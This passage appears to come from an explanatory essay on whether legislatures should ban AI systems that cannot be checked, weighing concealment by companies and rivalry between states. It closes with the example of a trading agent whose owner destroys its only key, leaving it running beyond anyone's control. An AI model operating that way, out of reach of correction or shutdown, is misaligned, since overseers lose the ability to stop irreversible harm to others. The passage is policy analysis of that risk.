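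A ban may also make the systems it targets harder to detect. A company that would have registered a secret model if it were lawful might instead move it abroad or stop mentioning it, so outsiders would not even know it exists. Governments also fear that rivals will ignore a ban and gain an advantage, especially in defence. That fear is weakest for uses with little strategic value, such as scoring benefit claims, so a legislature could ban uncheckable systems for those uses without waiting for other countries.

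The case for a ban is strongest when a system is powerful, cannot be checked and can do irreversible harm. The trading agent whose owner destroys its only key meets all three conditions if it has enough money. A fine would come too late once the agent is running.
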